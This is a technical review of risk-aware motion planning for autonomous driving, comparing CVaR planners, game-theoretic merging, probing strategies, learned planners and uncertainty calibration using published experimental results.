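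They tested it at level 0.9 on four abstract tasks. In one, a dangerous area gave a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so an ordinary planner gained nothing by staying out, but the average over the worst 10% of outcomes is a loss of 90. With one of the two solvers tested, the change reduced the time spent in such areas from about four steps per run to 0.04, and the planner still always reached its goal.

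The result was less favourable when the task was to push an object past an obstacle. Collisions with the same solver fell from 2.79 to 1.66 per run, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 64% to 33%. The planners also had up to 4 seconds of computing time before each step, and a car at 15 metres per second would travel 60 metres in that time.

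## Does it help to predict how other drivers will react to the car?

Many planners first forecast how the other cars will move and then choose a trajectory to fit the forecast. They use the same forecast whether the ego vehicle speeds up, brakes or pulls out. In dense traffic, this can leave the planner with no acceptable trajectory. If the forecast shows a steady stream of cars 10 metres apart, every merge looks unsafe, although one of those drivers would probably slow down once the ego vehicle began to move over.

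The alternative is to forecast a separate response to each candidate plan. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 19 million recorded scenes to forecast 15 seconds of driving, with or without being given the path that one nearby vehicle later took. Over more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, this information cut the average position error from 3.49 to 3.14 metres, about 10%. The error of the best of six forecast paths hardly changed (1.21 to 1.17 metres), which suggests that the information mainly helped the network estimate which manoeuvre was likely.

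A planner needs to know what its own choice would cause. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue that models that predict other drivers' reactions from the car's plan may be too confident about how much the car can influence those drivers, so relying on such models is risky for a planner. Suppose half of all drivers are about to yield. Human drivers look for small signs of this. They merge ahead in 80% of the cases where the other driver is about to yield and in only 10% of the rest, so the other driver yields in 0.40/0.45, or 89%, of recorded merges. A model that misses those signs will forecast an 89% chance of yielding for any merge, but if the car merges regardless of the signs, only half the drivers may yield. Tang and colleagues propose treating the plan as an intervention in the scene instead of as evidence about what the other driver was going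 to do.

Forecasting responses is also circular, because the planner needs a forecast to choose a plan and the forecast depends on the plan. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) handles this by simulating the reactions to every plan it considers. *INTERACT* (2026) saves computation by running its prediction model once for each of a few intentions. It then refines each plan but penalises large changes, so that the predicted reaction still applies. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) repeatedly computes the ego vehicle's best response to the other drivers and theirs to it. It gives the revised forecast more weight if that forecast matches a driver's observed motion better than the original did.

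### A merge as a game

Game theory deals with decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the table for this invented merge, each cell lists the ego vehicle's cost first and the other driver's second.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle merges ahead | 1, 2 | 100, 100 |
| Ego vehicle merges behind | 6, 5 | 4, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own choice. This merge has two equilibria. Either the ego vehicle merges ahead and the other driver yields, or it merges behind and the other driver keeps going. The game alone doesn't determine which will happen.

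A Stackelberg game removes the ambiguity by having one player, the leader, move first and the other respond. If the ego vehicle leads, it merges ahead, because the other driver prefers a penalty of 2 to a penalty of 100. If the other driver leads, the ego vehicle merges behind. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes a planner that makes the ego vehicle the leader. Zhang, Han and Grammatico observe in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) that most methods make this choice, and that the reason is not always clear.

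The other driver may not have seen the car, or may expect it to back off. If the driver yields with probability p, the expected cost is 100 − 99p for merging ahead and 4 + 2p for merging behind, so merging ahead is better only if p is above about 95%. A planner that assumes a rational driver will always yield sets p to 100%, so it merges ahead.

### One hundred merges in 2023

Zhang and colleagues built a planner that chooses a gap by solving a game like this one. It forecasts how the driver behind will behave if they are yielding and if they are assertive. Both forecasts assume the driver reacts to the merging car as if the gap were longer than it is. When the car is half a lane away, the gap is multiplied by β, so with β at 3 the driver treats a 10-metre gap as 30 metres and barely slows. Branch MPC then computes the exact trajectory, with one continuation for a yielding driver and another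 for an assertive one.

They compared it with five other planners in 100 four-second scenarios from recordings of a motorway on-ramp. They tested each planner first with log replay and then with reactive traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. PGame and iLQGame are earlier game-theoretic planners. PGame chooses among sampled trajectories, while iLQGame optimises the trajectories of all vehicles together. In the table, the first figure is for log replay and the second for reactive traffic.

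| Planner | Collision rate | RMS jerk (m/s³) | Average peak jerk (m/s³) | Sideways distance still to cover (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game plus branching | 0% → 0% | 0.21 → 0.24 | 0.52 → 0.60 | 1.21 → 1.09 |
| Nash equilibrium, no branching | 0% → 0% | 0.21 → 0.24 | 0.52 → 0.60 | 1.20 → 1.07 |
| Stackelberg | 1% → 0% | 0.21 → 0.24 | 0.49 → 0.57 | 1.13 → 0.97 |
| Assumes that others yield | 1% → 0% | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.48 → 0.56 | 1.13 → 0.96 |
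| PGame | 6% → 2% | 0.42 → 0.39 | 5.77 → 4.74 | 0.78 → 0.55 |
| iLQGame | 5% → 1% | 1.45 → 1.12 | 2.97 → 2.98 | 0.92 → 0.60 |

PGame and iLQGame moved over fastest and had the roughest rides. PGame's average peak jerk was above nuPlan's longitudinal limit of 4.13 with both log replay and reactive traffic. The difference between six collisions and none with log replay is unlikely to be due to chance (p about 0.03), but the difference between two and none with reactive traffic could easily be due to chance.

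The planners were the same in both tests, so the fall in collisions came from the change in simulated drivers. Replayed drivers never brake for a merging car, so log replay overstates how often assertive planners would crash. Reactive drivers brake much as planners that assume yielding predict, so the reactive test can't show what happens when that assumption is wrong. Real drivers fall somewhere between the two, but neither test measures where.

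The Nash planner without branching also had no collisions, so the comparison doesn't show that branching prevents them. Branching did help in one scenario that Zhang and colleagues examined closely. A driver slowed for the first second, as if to yield, and then sped up. The planner that assumed the driver would yield reacted too late and crashed. The other two planners abandoned the merge in time, with a lowest time to collision of 4.1 seconds with branching and 2.5 seconds without.

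### Moving to find out

Probing means moving slightly to learn whether another driver will give way. In a ramp merge in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), the car doesn't know whether the other driver is cautious or aggressive. After 0.8 seconds it accelerates briefly, though this means following its intended motion less closely. The other driver yields, and the car's estimate settles on "cautious".

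The merge table shows when the car benefits from finding out what the other driver will do. At a 50% chance of yielding, the best choice without more information is to merge behind, at an expected cost of 5. If the car first learned what the driver would do, the cost would be 1 half the time and 4 half the time, or 2.5 on average. A probe that costs 1 and gives a clear answer is therefore worthwhile. At a 5% chance of yielding, the answer would reduce the expected cost by only 0.25, because the car would nearly always merge behind anyway. At 99%, the reduction would be 0.96, slightly less than the cost of the probe.

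*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of forecasting reactions and of probing, which means acting to learn how the other driver behaves, by adding these abilities to model predictive control (MPC) in steps. One probing planner has a reward for information in its cost function. The other has no such reward but predicts how its belief about the driver will change along each branch of its plan, so it probes only if what it learns would improve its later choices. Each planner merged 600 times in front of or behind one other car, whose driver was cautious in half the runs and aggressive in the other half.

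| Planner | Merged ahead | Average time | Average closest distance | Average peak acceleration or braking | Computing time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1.0% | 5.85 s | 4.13 m | 3.39 m/s² | 0.05 s |
| Branching, no reactions | 4.6% | 5.22 s | 1.99 m | 2.21 m/s² | 0.32 s |
| Branching, with reactions | 24.6% | 4.93 s | 2.67 m | 1.02 m/s² | 0.43 s |
| Probing, reward for information | 47.3% | 4.62 s | 3.11 m | 1.52 m/s² | 0.43 s |
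| Probing, predicted beliefs | 43.0% | 4.65 s | 3.02 m | 0.93 m/s² | 1.15 s |

Forecasting other drivers' reactions improved every measure of driving. The car merged sooner, kept a larger distance and halved its peak acceleration or braking. With probing, the car merged ahead much more often still, but saved only about 0.3 seconds on average. The planner with a reward for information sometimes probed needlessly, which made its ride rougher than that of the planner with predicted beliefs.

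None of the planners collided. However, the simulated driver followed the same formula that the reaction-aware planners used to predict it, so the test measures how much accurate forecasts help, not whether a planner can make them. The plans used steps of 0.05 seconds, but only the robust planner was fast enough to replan at every step.

### Two studies of probing

*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2023) tests whether information-gathering moves help on average. Its planner treats merging as a POMDP. It estimates each driver's driving style from past motion, then searches through sequences of manoeuvres such as merging, giving way or driving more assertively. The paper compares this planner with QMDP, which also updates its estimates from observations but doesn't choose moves to gather information,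 because it plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next step.

Across 100 random scenarios with four to seven vehicles, the two planners had similar scores for safety and speed and took similar times to merge. The full planner improved a little further with more computation. Arbabi and colleagues conclude that information-gathering moves gave no significant advantage on average in this setting.

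Learning about individual drivers from observation did matter. A planner that couldn't do this stayed defensive and merged later. Another, which assumed that every driver was "normal", was the least safe of those that planned ahead. Its score fell when it had more time to plan, because the extra computation only made it act more consistently on this false assumption.

The 2026 controller in *When to Probe and When to Act* gives probing a larger role. It tracks the variance of its estimate of the other driver's character and converts it into "clarity":

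clarity = 1 / (1 + variance)

A variance of 1 gives a clarity of 0.5, and a variance of 0.25 gives 0.8. The cost function penalises low clarity, so it favours probing while uncertainty is high, and this effect weakens as the controller learns. Low clarity also raises the safety margin that the plan must keep in its worst 5% of cases.

The researchers ran the planner 500 times in a lane merge and 500 times at a junction without signals, with one other car each time. It succeeded in 94.6% of the merge runs and 93.2% of the junction runs, and collided in 1.2% and 1.4%. A planner that used conditional value at risk (CVaR) but didn't model the driver's character succeeded in 85.6% and 82.6%, and collided in 3.2% and 3.8%. The closest competing planner, which also takes account of what its moves will reveal, succeeded in 92.6% and 91.6%. It was faster in both scenes, and its lower success rate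 in the merge could be due to chance (p about 0.2).

The researchers also compared reduced versions over 2,880 runs in total.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed CVaR margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probing without an adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Full controller | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

The full controller avoided most of the delay caused by the fixed margin but had slightly more collisions. No version kept the adaptive margin and removed only the probing, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from probing.

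The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Arbabi and colleagues isolated the incentive to probe and found little average benefit in mixed traffic, where the planner could often learn enough by watching the other cars. The 2026 tests involved only one other car, started both cars near the point of conflict, and changed several things at once. Qi and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the results. They trained a neural network to pick the simplest adequate planner at each moment. It chose the probing planner in only 1.4% of time steps, yet the car still merged ahead in 44.8% of runs. So probing can matter a great deal in a few moments and hardly affect the average over ordinary driving.

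Low clarity is also an imperfect signal of when to probe. In the merge table, knowing the driver's choice is worth most, about 4.75, when the chance of yielding is 95%. At that point the car is fairly sure what the driver will do but is close to undecided about its own action. A rule based only on uncertainty would give the car less incentive to probe at 95% than at 50%, where knowing the driver's choice is worth 2.5.

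Both studies mostly assume that a driver's character stays the same during the encounter. Arbabi and colleagues tested one exception, a normal driver who turned aggressive after 3 seconds and closed the gap. Their car had sped up to merge ahead, but it then braked rapidly to a stop near the end of the merging zone and let the driver pass.

### Estimating a driver's attitude to risk

Instead of probing, a planner can judge drivers by how they have been driving. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, watch a driver for 5 seconds and compute a score for aggressiveness from behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and weaving. A linear formula converts the score into a risk parameter θ, and the planner then solves a game in which each driver minimises

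(1/θ) × log E[exp(θ × cost)]

A driver with a positive θ avoids risk, and one with a negative θ seeks it. Suppose a manoeuvre has a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability. A driver with θ = 0.2 treats it like a guaranteed cost of 7.2, and one with θ = −0.2 like a guaranteed cost of 2.8. The risk-seeking driver is more likely to contest a gap, so the planner yields more readily and keeps a greater distance.

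In a user study, 26 of 27 people correctly picked the more aggressive of two simulated drivers. Assuming every driver was neutral changed the closest distance between cars by at most 10%, or about 4 centimetres. Chandra and colleagues estimated the risk parameter in one simulator and planned in another, so the planner never had to respond to a driver who was reacting to it. The study shows that the parameter produces recognisable driving styles, but provides little evidence on whether estimating it prevents collisions.

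*GamePlan* (Chandra and Manocha, 2021) uses the same aggressiveness score to order drivers at junctions, roundabouts and merges, with the most aggressive going first. This avoids pressuring impatient drivers to wait, but it could also reward bad driving. Arbabi and colleagues raise a related worry that some drivers may become combative towards autonomous cars that always put safety first.

### Who bears the risk of pressing ahead?

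Probing can change what a driver does as well as reveal it. In one episode in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), repeated probing shifts the other driver from neutral towards yielding. The objection is that such a car gets through by making other people brake, and they bear part of the risk if they react late. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), Sun, Zhan and colleagues warned that game-theoretic cars were starting to cut people off and inch forward at junctions to go first. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) finds that planners that count only the car's own risk expose others to significantly more risk.

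Sun and colleagues reply that the fault lies in the cost function, and charge the car for the inconvenience it causes:

cost = own cost + λ × max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the alternative)

The weight λ sets how courteous the car is. In the merge table, if the other driver's cost would have been 0 without the car, merging ahead has a cost of 1 + 2λ and merging behind has a cost of 4. The car therefore merges behind once λ exceeds 1.5. In the paper's simulations, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged, so the other driver braked less. When turning left, a courteous car waited for oncoming traffic, while a selfish one forced that traffic to brake.

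How a courteous car behaves can depend on which alternative its actions are compared with. Suppose a human driver wants to turn right into the path of an autonomous car that is going straight. If the alternative is that the car carries on as before, going first leaves the human no worse off, so the courteous car goes first. If the alternative is that the car isn't there, or does all it can to help, the courteous car slows down and lets the human go.

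The courtesy term also relies on a forecast of the other driver's response. Sun and colleagues assume that the other driver will do whatever is best for himself or herself, so in the merge table the planner counts the penalty of 2 for yielding and never the 100 for a collision. With λ at 1, it would merge ahead of a driver even if that driver hadn't seen the car. The courtesy term discourages merging ahead, but the planner must still account for the chance that the driver won't yield.

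## How do learned planners handle risk?

In the planners described so far, engineers wrote most of the rules for choosing a motion, even when a neural network supplied the forecasts. A learned planner learns these rules from recorded driving or from practice in a simulator. Its designers can make it cautious through the reward it learns from, its estimate of bad outcomes, disagreement among several networks, or a filter that corrects its actions.

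### Copying an expert or learning by trial and error

In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce what an expert driver did in each recorded situation. This requires no formula for good driving, but Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *SAFER* that skilled drivers make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. When small errors take the car into situations unlike those recorded, the network has little to copy and the errors grow. One remedy is to let the network drive while the expert labels the right action in every situation it reaches.

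In reinforcement learning, the planner tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward r after each step and learns to increase the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. The planner trains on the results of its own mistakes, but it needs to make many of them to learn. The network that Qu and colleagues use as their expert in the CARLA simulator was trained for 11.8 million steps, or about 328 hours of driving at ten steps a second.

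The simplest way to make a learned planner careful is to penalise collisions in its reward, but the penalty may be too small. In Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, the reward for longer routes includes the car's speed divided by 5 at every step, while a collision subtracts 1. A car travelling at 10 metres per second gains 2 per step from its speed, so the penalty cancels only half a step of that reward. The car may also lose later rewards, including 100 for reaching its destination. Hu and colleagues give their own planner a separate limit on predicted risk.

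### Learning the range of outcomes

Standard reinforcement learning estimates the average return of each action. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains networks to estimate the distribution of returns, using 32 quantiles. Its planner, RUDC, learns to maximise the average of the worst quarter of returns, which corresponds to conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.75.

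Li and colleagues tested risk-aversion levels from 0 to 0.9. At 0.9, the car treated normal situations as dangerous and tended to freeze. At 0, where the planner uses the ordinary average, the car broke safety limits more often. The number of quantiles also affects which risks the network can detect. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest marks the worst 1.6% of outcomes, so the network could miss a 1% chance of a crash.

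RUDC has five of these networks. Each learns from a different random share of the driving experience and has a fixed random function added to its output, which helps the networks disagree where they have seen little data. Li and colleagues combine two variances into one measure of uncertainty:

σ = √(variance between the networks' tail averages + average variance within the tails)

The variance between the networks is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the variance within the tails is the aleatoric part.

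### Correcting the chosen action

A control barrier function is a formula h that is zero or more when the car is safe. Li and colleagues use

h = (distance to the other vehicle)² − (required distance)²

At each step, a safety filter looks for the smallest change to the chosen steering and acceleration that satisfies

next h ≥ (1 − λ) × present h

With λ at 0.1, h may shrink by at most 10% per step. If the required distance is 5 metres and the planner acts ten times a second, the car may approach at up to 6.8 metres per second from 15 metres away, 2.5 from 8 metres and 0.9 from 6 metres. The car can therefore get close only slowly, which is a problem at a busy junction where road users have to pass close to each other.

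RUDC loosens this condition when the uncertainty σ is below the 95th percentile and tightens it above that, more steeply from the 97.5th percentile. Loosening gives up the strict guarantee, because a car already at the required distance may then move closer. The filter also assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, although a small network corrects some of its prediction errors.

Li and colleagues tested RUDC at a simulated junction without traffic lights. In the table, a violation is a collision or traffic offence that ends the run, and a frozen run times out because the car makes too little progress. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning method. USL and QPSL both use a learned estimate of an action's safety cost to correct the action.

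| Planner | Success | Violations | Frozen | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUDC | 92.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.3 m/s |
| RUDC without the filter | 89.4% | 10.1% | 0.1% | 7.8 m/s |
| Filter that ignores uncertainty | 9.2% | 4.6% | 86.2% | 3.8 m/s |
| USL | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 8.7 m/s |
| SAC | 75.4% | 21.1% | 3.5% | 8.5 m/s |
| QPSL | 77.3% | 22.5% | 0.2% | 8.9 m/s |

QPSL was the fastest and had the most violations. RUDC had less than half as many violations as USL, the most successful of the competing methods, but drove 16% slower. In a test with denser traffic and only left turns, violations rose to 7.9% for RUDC and 16.5% for USL, and RUDC drove 20% slower than USL. RUDC's success rate in the first test was 3.8 points higher than USL's, which is about the standard deviation of USL's result (3.7).

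Without the filter, RUDC did slightly better than USL. Adding the filter more than halved violations, but it also reduced speed by half a metre per second and made the vehicle freeze in a few runs. In Han and Zhu's small-robot tests, a filter also prevented many collisions that CVaR alone did not.

### Learning to distrust a forecast

*Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for uncertainty about other drivers during training. Its planner, UAMP, predicts the probability that each nearby driver will keep speed, accelerate, slow down or change lanes to either side. It measures the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy, −Σ p log p, and averages these entropies, giving closer vehicles more weight. This average, ε, sets how far the true probabilities might be from the forecast. UAMP then learns from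 the worst expected return within that range.

Suppose the forecast gives a 90% chance that a neighbouring car keeps its lane, for a return of 10, and a 10% chance that it cuts in, for a return of −50. The expected return is 4. The forecast's entropy is 0.325, so UAMP may shift up to 32.5 percentage points of probability to the worse outcome. The full shift raises the chance of a cut-in to 42.5% and lowers the expected return to −15.5.

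An ε of 1 already allows every possible forecast, but the entropy of a forecast over five actions can reach 1.61. A forecast of 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% has an entropy of 1.16, so in principle UAMP would learn only from the worst case, even though one action is clearly the most likely. In practice, UAMP checks only a sample of cases. The rule also gives little protection against forecasts that are confident but wrong, because their entropy is low.

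Cheng and colleagues compared UAMP with five other planners in the traffic simulator SUMO. They report that UAMP cut jerk by 41.2% on a two-lane road and 34.7% on a four-lane road relative to IPPO, a standard method that trains each car independently. However, they measured root-mean-square (RMS) acceleration, so the result shows gentler acceleration and braking but not necessarily less jerk. UAMP's average speed was 5% higher than IPPO's on two lanes and 10% lower on four. Its travel time on four lanes was still shorter, which is hard to reconcile with the lower speed if both planners covered the same distance.

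When most human drivers were aggressive, UAMP, a learned planner, took 20.9 time steps to finish, compared with 18.2 for another learned planner and 19.5 for MVCM, a car-following formula. UAMP's RMS acceleration was less than a quarter of theirs. Both UAMP and MVCM completed every run without a collision in the main tests on all three road layouts, so these tests do not show that UAMP is safer than a simple rule.

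### Progress first, then safety

The order of training can also affect how cautious a planner becomes. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, studied AutoDrive-P³, a planner built on a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text. It first learns by imitation. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it proposes several trajectories for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely:

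advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four trajectories earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the last of them for a crash, their advantages are 0.85, 0.57, 0.28 and −1.70.

Ye and colleagues used two rewards. The first is the full NAVSIM score, which they treat as a progress reward even though it includes safety, because progress is the easiest part to improve. The second is zero for any plan that scores zero for collisions or for staying on the road. Otherwise, it rewards safety and ending near the human driver's position. The table gives NAVSIM scores out of 100 for different ways of combining progress and safety training.

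| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Progress | Time to collision | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 88.8 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Safety only | **99.1** | **97.7** | 81.5 | **97.3** | 89.7 |
| Both at once | 98.0 | 94.2 | 85.4 | 94.0 | 85.9 |
| Safety, then progress | 98.9 | **97.7** | 83.7 | 96.6 | 90.2 |
| Progress, then safety | 98.6 | 97.3 | **88.9** | 95.5 | **91.8** |

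Training on the NAVSIM score initially lowered it from 87.8 after imitation to 85.7, because the planner learned to drive further before it learned to do so safely. Safety training then reversed most of this drop, and it preserved the planner's progress by penalising large departures from the first-stage planner. Safety training from the start had the opposite problem, because the planner explored only cautious trajectories close to those it already knew.

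Training for progress and then safety scored higher than progress-only training on every safety measure, with no loss of progress. It was not safer than training for safety and then progress, scoring 5.2 points higher on progress but 0.3 points lower on collisions. Its collision score was 1.4 points short of perfect rather than 1.1, a gap about a quarter larger.

NAVSIM's score weights also influenced the final design. Adding time to collision to the safety reward improved all three safety scores, but progress fell to 86.9 and the overall score to 91.2, so Ye and colleagues left it out.

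With a second planner, ReCogDrive, the same order of training improved safety but slightly reduced progress, from 86.5 to 85.9. The overall score rose from 90.6 to 91.0, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 0.56 points that NAVSIM's developers found when they retrained one of their own planners. The reduction in training is clearer, since the new schedule took five or six passes through the data instead of ten.

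### Learning from staged crashes

Expert driving contains few mistakes, so Qu and colleagues staged them in simulation to develop their planner, SAFER. In the CARLA simulator, 13 partly trained drivers and deliberate errors such as late braking helped produce about 30,000 collisions in 22 million steps. An expert network labelled every situation with the action it would have taken. These data were used to train a world model, a network that predicts what follows from an action, on the consequences of both bad and good driving.

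Ten times a second, the planner scores 270 candidate sequences of actions for the next 1.6 seconds:

score = predicted return − 50 × average predicted collision probability

The probability at each moment is the chance that a collision has happened by then, so earlier crashes receive a larger penalty. A crash that is certain from the first step receives a penalty of 50, and one certain from halfway through receives 25.

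Hard braking often comes just before a crash in the training data, so a network could learn that braking raises the risk. Qu and colleagues counter this by penalising the network whenever it predicts more risk for a plan with extra braking than for the original plan. A planner that picks the candidate with the highest predicted score also tends to pick one whose score is too optimistic. If 270 equally good candidates had independent prediction errors, the top score would be about 2.8 standard deviations too high on average. The staged failures help by making the predictions more accurate for dangerous actions.

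Qu and colleagues tested each stage of SAFER on 76 routes, each with three sets of traffic, for a total of 228 drives. The driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences. The last column gives the average change in the acceleration command from one step to the next, on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle).

| Version | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Route completion | Drives that ended stuck | Driving score | Change in acceleration command |
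|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 19.5 | 92.1% | 14.9% | 0.65 | **0.038** |
| Planning, no collision price | 20.6 | 96.5% | 7.0% | 0.62 | 0.244 |
| With collision price | 12.7 | **97.8%** | **4.8%** | 0.70 | 0.243 |
| With practice in its own simulated driving | 8.8 | 96.7% | 6.6% | 0.77 | 0.194 |
| With extra pedestrian data | **5.5** | 95.0% | 11.0% | **0.80** | 0.172 |

The collision penalty reduced pedestrian collisions without lowering route completion. The last change added 6.5 million steps of data, including pedestrians who walk into the car's path. Pedestrian collisions then fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 kilometres, but the car got stuck more often and completed slightly less of each route. The rise in driving score was not statistically significant. The fall in pedestrian collisions could also be due to chance (p about 0.1), because the final version hit only 20 pedestrians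 while moving. The final version's commands still changed more than four times as much from step to step as the imitation planner's.

Qu and colleagues also trained DreamerV3, a general reinforcement learning method that improves its policy inside a world model, on the same data. It had only 1.1 pedestrian collisions per 100 kilometres, with about the same route completion (94%) and driving score (0.82) as SAFER. A planner can therefore learn caution without a separate penalty for collisions. The ranking changed in another simulator, MetaDrive, where an opposing car tried to cause crashes. SAFER crashed in 31.4% of those runs and DreamerV3 in 44.3%, while CurricuVLM, which trains on generated dangerous scenarios, crashed in 25.1%.

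SAFER appears to predict other drivers' crashes better than its own. In a sample of recorded crashes from the training data, it assigned a crash probability above one half to at least 95% of them from one second before impact, with no false alarms in crash-free driving. In the final version's own test drives, it did so for only about 5% of collisions at any point in the last 1.6 seconds. Some of this drop is expected because the planner avoids the crashes it predicts, leaving only those it misses.

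### Who chose and tuned the baselines?

Developers of learned planners often describe them as safer with little or no loss of efficiency. They usually choose the methods they compare against, and often train them too. Hu and colleagues, for example, say they tuned the baselines carefully and trained all the planners under identical settings, but identical settings can suit one method better than another.

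Li and colleagues gave all five safe-learning baselines the same cost limit of 0.2. In QPSL this limits the cost of a single step, while in some of the others it limits the predicted total of future costs. One baseline, Recovery RL, froze in 42% of runs, while QPSL hardly ever froze but had violations in 22.5%. The limit may have been too strict for Recovery RL and too loose for QPSL. Li and colleagues also tuned one of their two fixed filters to minimise violations, a measure that favours a car that barely moves. That filter froze in 82% of runs, so the comparison doesn't show how well a fixed filter could work if it were also tuned for progress.

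UAMP's improvement in smoothness also depends on which baseline is used. On two lanes, UAMP was 41.2% better than IPPO, the smoothest of the other planners that Cheng and colleagues tested. On four lanes, it was 34.7% better than IPPO, but IPPO was the roughest planner there. Its improvement over MVCM, the smoothest competitor on four lanes, was 8%.

Hu and colleagues claim better safety and efficiency than leading methods and human drivers. Their driving score weights success at 80% and average speed, as a share of the maximum allowed, at 20%. At two signalled junctions in heavy traffic, their planner scored 0.98 with 96% success, and SAC scored 0.84 with 74%. For the formula to give these scores, SAC would have had to average about 24% above the maximum speed and the new planner about 6% above it. Either the cars broke the limit or the published scores don't follow the formula. In both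 cases, the new planner's higher score comes from more successful runs and isn't evidence of faster driving. In the same test, the Intelligent Driver Model with a fixed lane-following rule had 93% success and the same 3% collision rate as the new planner.

A fairer test would vary how cautious each planner is and compare their speeds at the same collision rate. Li and colleagues varied the CVaR level of their own planner, RUDC, but kept the baselines' cost limit fixed. With a stricter limit, the baseline USL might have matched RUDC's violation rate, and we would need USL's speed at that limit to judge whether RUDC is more efficient.

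## What happens when the planner misjudges its own uncertainty?

A probabilistic planner depends on an estimate of how wrong its forecasts may be. If the estimate is too low, the planner is overconfident and leaves too little room. If it is too high, the planner is underconfident and should be slow but safe, though some planners drive more aggressively as their uncertainty grows.

### Calibration and the Brier score

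A forecast is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Predicted positions can be checked by drawing ellipses around the predicted point at one, two and three standard deviations. If the errors are Gaussian, the true position should fall inside these ellipses 39%, 86% and 99% of the time, respectively. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, ran this check on a widely used pedestrian predictor. Averaged over four sets of recordings, the three-standard-deviation ellipse contained only about 89% of the true positions, so pedestrians were outside it about ten times as often as they should have been.

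The Brier score measures the quality of probability forecasts, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose 10 of 100 similar moments end in a collision. A planner that predicts 10% every time scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090. Predicting 1% every time scores 0.098, and predicting 30% scores 0.130. A planner can improve on 0.090 by distinguishing riskier moments from safer ones. If it predicts 40% for 20 moments, of which 8 end in a collision, and 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 do, it is still calibrated but scores 0.068.

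A low Brier score can be misleading when collisions are rare, because a planner that always predicts zero risk gets a score equal to the collision rate. That score is 0.100 here and would be 0.001 if one moment in a thousand ended in a collision.

### A robot in a crowded corridor

In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) deliberately gave a planner wrong uncertainty estimates. They simulated a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second. It had to travel 36 metres along a featureless corridor 6 metres wide, among pedestrians who walked alongside it or across its path. They tested three pedestrian densities, with at least 100 runs per setting.

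The robot is uncertain about its own position and about where the pedestrians will go. Twenty times a second, its planner tries 400 random variations of its previous plan for the next 2 seconds and estimates the collision probability at each step. It then averages the variations, giving more weight to those with a lower total penalty. Collision risk adds to the penalty, and a chance constraint is meant to exclude the riskiest variations.

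The table shows the results in the densest corridor. "Too close" is the share of time steps in which the robot was less than 0.8 metres from a pedestrian, measured centre to centre.

| Prediction uncertainty | Position uncertainty | Reached the goal | Average time | Too close | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | 78.0% | 48.2 s | 4.2% | not reported |
| Too low | Too low | 87.7% | 47.3 s | 4.8% | 0.09% |
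| Too low | Too high | 47.3% | 46.7 s | 5.3% | 0.04% |
| Too high | Too low | 95.4% | 56.9 s | 4.1% | 1.59% |
| Too high | Too high | 67.3% | 47.1 s | 4.8% | 0.76% |

Serfling and colleagues found that inflating only the prediction uncertainty made the robot slow and reliable. When they also inflated the position uncertainty, the robot sped up and reached its goal much less often, while the planner's risk estimate halved.

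### Probability dilution

Serfling and colleagues attribute this result to probability dilution. The probabilities of all the places where a pedestrian might be add up to 100%. If the planner spreads them over a larger area, the probability at any one spot is lower, including the spot the robot is about to occupy.

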